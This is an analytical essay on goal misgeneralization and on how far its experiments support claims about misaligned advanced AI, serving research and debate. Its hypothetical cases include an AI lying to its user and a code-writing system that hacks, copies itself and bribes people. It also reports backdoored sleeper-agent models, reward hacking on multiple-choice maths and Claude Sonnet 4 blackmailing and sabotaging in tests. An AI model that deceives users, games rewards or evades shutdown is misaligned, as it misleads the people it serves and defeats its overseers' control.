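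Researchers usually call such a link a spurious correlation, meaning that a feature goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Saying that the classifier has the goal of detecting rulers adds little to this. Attributing a goal to an agent helps to predict what it will do next. For example, if we know that the agent among the spheres is following its partner, we can predict that it will jump an unfamiliar obstacle to keep up. A classifier gives only one label per picture, so it has no course of action to adjust. Its labeling of pictures with rulers as malignant is the evidence both that it can still detect features and that it has the supposed goal.

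Di Langosco and colleagues also consider failures of capability and of goal hard to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. The classifiers better support another argument in *Goal Misgeneralization*, that more varied training data would help prevent the problem but designers have to anticipate which kinds of variety matter. Designers have often failed to do so even for a task as simple as sorting pictures.

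### Found cases and designed cases

The DeepMind team came across two of its five cases and designed the other three. In an exchange collected in *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Kaufmann asked whether the results had taken much "coaxing". Rohin Shah, one of the paper's two lead authors, answered from memory that cultural transmission and InstructGPT had taken none. For cultural transmission, the team did write the anti-expert and stop the partner from disappearing, but Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen their agent copy a wrong route, and Edward Hughes, one of those colleagues, pointed the case out.

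Monster Gridworld took a lot of adjustment. From the start, the team wanted to produce a specific failure, in which an agent needs shields in short episodes and keeps collecting them in long ones. In an early version, the agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In another, the agents seemed to wander without planning a path. Shah thought the objects had perhaps been too close together for planning to be worthwhile.

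The team first intended Tree Gridworld as a version of the same game for an agent that never stops learning. The agent usually failed to learn even to collect shields. After working on this for quite a while, the researchers removed the shields and kept a simpler task, which worked after some tuning.

The Gopher example began with a guess that a model that has to gather information for a task might come to treat gathering it as valuable in itself. The team tested this with the expressions task, which worked immediately. They dropped a news-summary test based on a similar guess, and Shah recalled many other attempts that were not good enough for the paper.

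The image classifier examples are also a mixture of planned and unplanned failures. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately put snow in every wolf picture, while the problems with rulers and hospitals turned up in research on medical diagnosis.

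## How far do the examples support claims about the goals of advanced AI?

People who worry about advanced AI use the examples in an argument with four steps. Experiments support the first two steps, but the last two rely on extrapolation and on hypothetical cases in *Goal Misgeneralization*.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Correct feedback can fit several goals | Every example |
| Real systems have learned the wrong goal and stayed competent | CoinRun, Keys and Chests, the agent that followed a wrong guide |
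| A much more capable system could do so too | Extrapolation, and a hypothetical scheduler |
| A system that understood its situation could hide its goal | A hypothetical deceptive model and a hypothetical code-writing system |

In the scheduler story, an AI system is trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's social life. She usually meets friends in restaurants, so it learns the goal of booking restaurants rather than the goal of arranging what she prefers. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The system knows what she wants, but it tries to change her mind by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease.

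The scheduler did not conceal its goal during training. Nobody noticed the goal because its training included no pandemic, just as CoinRun's included no misplaced coin. The DeepMind researchers call such conditions "fixed" features, and their other examples include cheap clean water and the absence of a major war. The experiments are good evidence that a goal can go unnoticed in this way, but none of them involved a system that understood what its users wanted and tried to talk them out of it.

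The argument about hiding a goal compares two imagined, very knowledgeable systems. One does its task as intended. The other is a deceptive model, which has an undesired goal and behaves well only because it knows that people might otherwise shut it down. Both would receive the same scores from correct feedback, so designers could not use the scores to tell which one they had. The conclusion follows only because the researchers assume that the deceptive model has this goal and knowledge, and they give no evidence that training would produce such a model.

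In their most dramatic story, a system writes code, and programmers compare its proposals and merge the good ones into their software. The system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", and for a long time writing useful code is the best way to do that. Once it learns enough about its own situation, it switches to a more effective plan, in which it hacks into other computers, runs copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. The researchers call the story "quite implausible" as written, and claim only that they know of no concrete technical reason why such a catastrophe could not happen.

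### From the examples to the argument

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, try to fill in the steps between the experiments and advanced AI. They start from Keys and Chests and from an InstructGPT example that they call speculative. To show why a wrong goal differs from a lack of ability, they describe an agent that plans using one learned part to predict the outcome of an action and another to score that outcome. Better predictions usually make the agent more reliable, but if the scores are wrong, better predictions make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

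More varied training would remove many of the accidental correlations behind the known examples. Ngo and colleagues argue that some would remain, because certain things help with almost any task. A system that needs resources for most of its tasks might come to value them for their own sake, much as the agent in Keys and Chests overvalued keys.

They then argue that capable systems will increasingly plan towards goals they represent internally, and that these goals will extend to new situations and longer periods. One piece of evidence is that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. This supports the claim that learned goals can apply broadly, but the goal that carried over was the intended one, so the example also counts against expecting a wrong goal to carry over instead.

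Their argument about deception does not rely on the experiments. They reason that a system with a long-term undesired goal and an understanding of its training would try to score well, so that people would deploy it and training would not change its goal. A later revision cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to behave well until the date indicated that they were in use, and badly afterwards. Safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. Because the researchers trained it in deliberately, the result shows that deceptive behaviour can last but doesn't show that it would arise by itself.

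*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a perfectly specified reward, and the experiment supports this claim. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls such studies the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". That is too strong, since the CoinRun agent went right because doing so had earned it a reward in every training level.

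In *Threat Model Literature Review*, DeepMind researchers compare ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. They list goal misgeneralization as a cause in seven, but cite neither the examples nor the spreadsheet. They count limited current evidence as a weakness of two of these accounts, one in which AI systems come to seek influence and one in which a system's abilities suddenly outgrow its alignment.

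Ngo and colleagues cite the research papers rather than the spreadsheet. Rose Hadshar's database, *Collected empirical evidence for misalignment and power-seeking behavior in AI* (2023), draws heavily on the spreadsheet itself and on Krakovna's older list of specification gaming. In an accompanying report, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Hadshar judged the evidence for specification gaming strong and the evidence for goal misgeneralization "more speculative". She had interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, and no sceptics. Krakovna, one of the six, agreed that the evidence for goal misgeneralization was weaker. She put about 60 percent of the weight on theoretical arguments and 40 percent on empirical examples, though she said she was "pulling this out of the air a little bit".

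### Selected cases and toy settings

The DeepMind researchers concede that their examples, many of them designed to produce goal misgeneralization, provide little evidence about how likely it is in practice. This matters for the argument that advanced AI will probably have the wrong goals, but not for the claim that such a failure is possible.

Hadshar's review adds that every example she found came from a demonstration rather than a deployed system, sometimes with crude differences between training and test. She found no case of real-world harm. She also argues that in realistic settings a wrong goal often makes a system perform its task badly. For example, a classifier that looks for rulers diagnoses tumours poorly, so a hospital is unlikely to adopt it.

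That safeguard works only if the mistake shows up before deployment. The imagined scheduler would have passed any test that used conversations from before the pandemic. As for harm, harmful cases may require systems that are more goal-directed, or reason more abstractly, than those of 2023. Jacob Hilton, another of Hadshar's interviewees, discussed the story of an AI that takes over the world to fetch coffee. He said that nobody had observed misgeneralization at such a high level of abstraction, and that nobody should expect to while AI systems could not reason at that level. This could explain why evidence of harm is missing, but the evidence would also be missing if the danger were not real. Hadshar leaves both possibilities open.

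### Is there a goal inside the system?

The experiments show how systems behave, but not whether they have internal goals or what those goals are. In her interview, Krakovna said that researchers use "goal misgeneralization" partly as "a shorthand", and that a system might be "just following the wrong heuristic or something".

Better measurements can at least rule out incompetence as the explanation for a failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents on both the right goal and the wrong one, which they never used in training. In Keys and Chests, where the wrong goal is hard to define, they counted the keys each agent carried. The test levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was collecting too many. In the levels that separated the two goals, agents that did badly on the right goal still did well on the wrong one. This shows that the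 agents had kept their skills, but not that they had a goal, because a learned habit could produce the same scores.

Hadshar replies that the distinction may not matter, because a capable system that behaves as though it has the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever is going on inside it. This reply works for the scheduler, since Alice gets the same bad advice either way, but not for the deceptive model. During training, that model behaves exactly like the intended one, so an observer who infers goals from behaviour would attribute the same goals to both. Any difference between them at that stage must be internal. DeepMind's definition deliberately sets no requirements for a system's internals, so an example can meet it without providing any evidence that systems form hidden goals.

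Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that networks usually have a separate goal to find. In their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people describe the resulting pattern as a goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Generating more plans would produce ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate, rather than a cunning plot to prevent lawsuits. So even a system that searches for plans with an explicit internal objective might not pursue that objective coherently in the world.

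Ngo and colleagues argue that developers will build systems that do more planning, because planning is an efficient way to use limited data. Their argument doesn't require today's systems to have internal goals. There is evidence of some of the relevant abilities in existing networks. In a simple car-racing game, a network trained only to earn reward also learned to predict the results of its actions, and the study of a maze-solving network found parts that track the cheese. But these abilities fall far short of having a long-term goal and concealing it.

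### Does it matter how many goals fit?

One could argue that if a million wrong goals and one right goal fit the training data, training will almost certainly produce a wrong one. In the general form of this argument, set out in the forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a space contains many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Belrose and Pope attack a version about scheming that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith described. In that version, many more goals would lead a system to behave well as a ploy than to behave well sincerely, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

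They answer with a parody about arithmetic. Researchers trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits, using 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all the training problems right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these functions are useless on any other problem, so counting them predicts that the network will fail on new sums. But such networks do learn to add.

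Networks can learn solutions that fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that was 98.5 percent accurate on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

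The DeepMind researchers had already accepted part of this objection. They wrote that their framework shows only that the intended and unintended goals are both possible, and that inductive bias will typically make one much more likely than the other. The objection therefore doesn't invalidate the examples, but it does mean that a wrong goal can't be assumed likely just because several goals fit the feedback.

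The examples also pose a problem for Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want". In CoinRun, the bias favoured running right over going for the coin, though moving the coin in a few training levels largely corrected this. A commenter on their essay pointed out that countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels, yet the agent learned to go for the coin. Both results make sense if training favours simple goals. The agent would then learn the intended goal when it is the simplest one that fits the training levels, and designers can often make it so by adding cases that rule out simpler goals.

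Steven Byrnes, replying to the essay, argues that this remedy would fail for a system capable of scheming. Almost any goal would give such a system a reason to answer correctly in training, so no training case could distinguish between the goals. He also rejects the arithmetic parody, because a sensible count gives more weight to simpler solutions and so does not imply that networks will fail to add. But he writes that scheming is "way beyond" the CoinRun agents, and he is unsure that it is a good way to think about current language models.

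Much then depends on the order in which a system learns things. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarizes an argument by Evan Hubinger that a system could avoid deception if training gave it the right goal before it understood its own situation. Hubinger thinks this unlikely, because once a goal works well, refining it further brings diminishing gains compared with improving the system's knowledge of the world. The reviewers object that he assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the system is already highly competent by the time it understands its situation. None of the games can settle this, because their agents never learned anything about being in training.

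### Evidence from language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) repeated the CoinRun design with language models, and call the failure goal misgeneralization. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them by reinforcement learning. The correct answer was always option A for one group of models, while its position varied for the other. The rewards were all correct, but models in the first group could earn them either by solving the problem or by choosing A. The researchers then tested both groups on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled.

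Many of the smaller models had learned to choose A. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82 percent after training with varied positions. After training with the answer always at A, it scored only 31 percent and chose A in 94 percent of cases. Models often worked out the right answer and then chose the wrong option. The table shows how often this happened, as judged by another language model.

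| Model | Trained with varied positions | Trained with the answer always at A |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 21.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% |

A second check compared only the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer and gave lower figures, such as 19 percent for the 3B model. Both checks show that the models had not simply lost their ability to do maths. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but Llama 3.1 8B did not, so size alone does not predict which models will fail.

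This is clear evidence that correct feedback can teach a language model the wrong rule, but weaker evidence that it can teach a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent used its skill at jumping to keep moving right, whereas these models did not need their arithmetic skills to choose A. The setup was also artificial, since the correct answer was option A in every training question.

Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a choice between a harmful act and honest work. After training on questions where the answer was always A, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose the harmful act in 84 percent of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. Someone who saw only the first arrangement might have concluded that training had given the model bad values.

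The habit was sometimes hard to remove. The researchers trained the affected models for another 200 steps with varied answer positions, and some returned almost to normal on maths. But in a small test of 50 questions on other subjects, two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A about 84 percent of the time.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem in Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when doing so would serve a goal it had been given, at an average rate of 22 percent. The researchers do not call this goal misgeneralization, and it does not clearly fit the definition. They mainly blame the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and hardly covered situations where the model acts on its own using software tools. They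 think the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from internet text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. They also found that the model they used to score answers was a poor judge of behaviour in these situations, so its feedback might not have been correct.

Their experiments do show which kinds of training carry over to new situations. Training on about 10,000 examples of the assistant always behaving well in situations much like the tests reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant also reasoned about ethics in its answers, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with a larger set of 85 million tokens (pieces of text) it fell to about 1 percent.

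A set of only 3 million tokens did equally well, although it looked quite different from the tests and consisted of an assistant advising users who faced ethical dilemmas. It also improved behaviour on a broader audit more than training on near-copies of the tests did. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19 percent.

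In a separate experiment, training on documents about those values and on stories of well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Further tests showed that the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results bear on the dispute about inductive bias because they show that designers can influence how a model behaves in situations outside its training examples. They also show that a good test score can mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the same tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.
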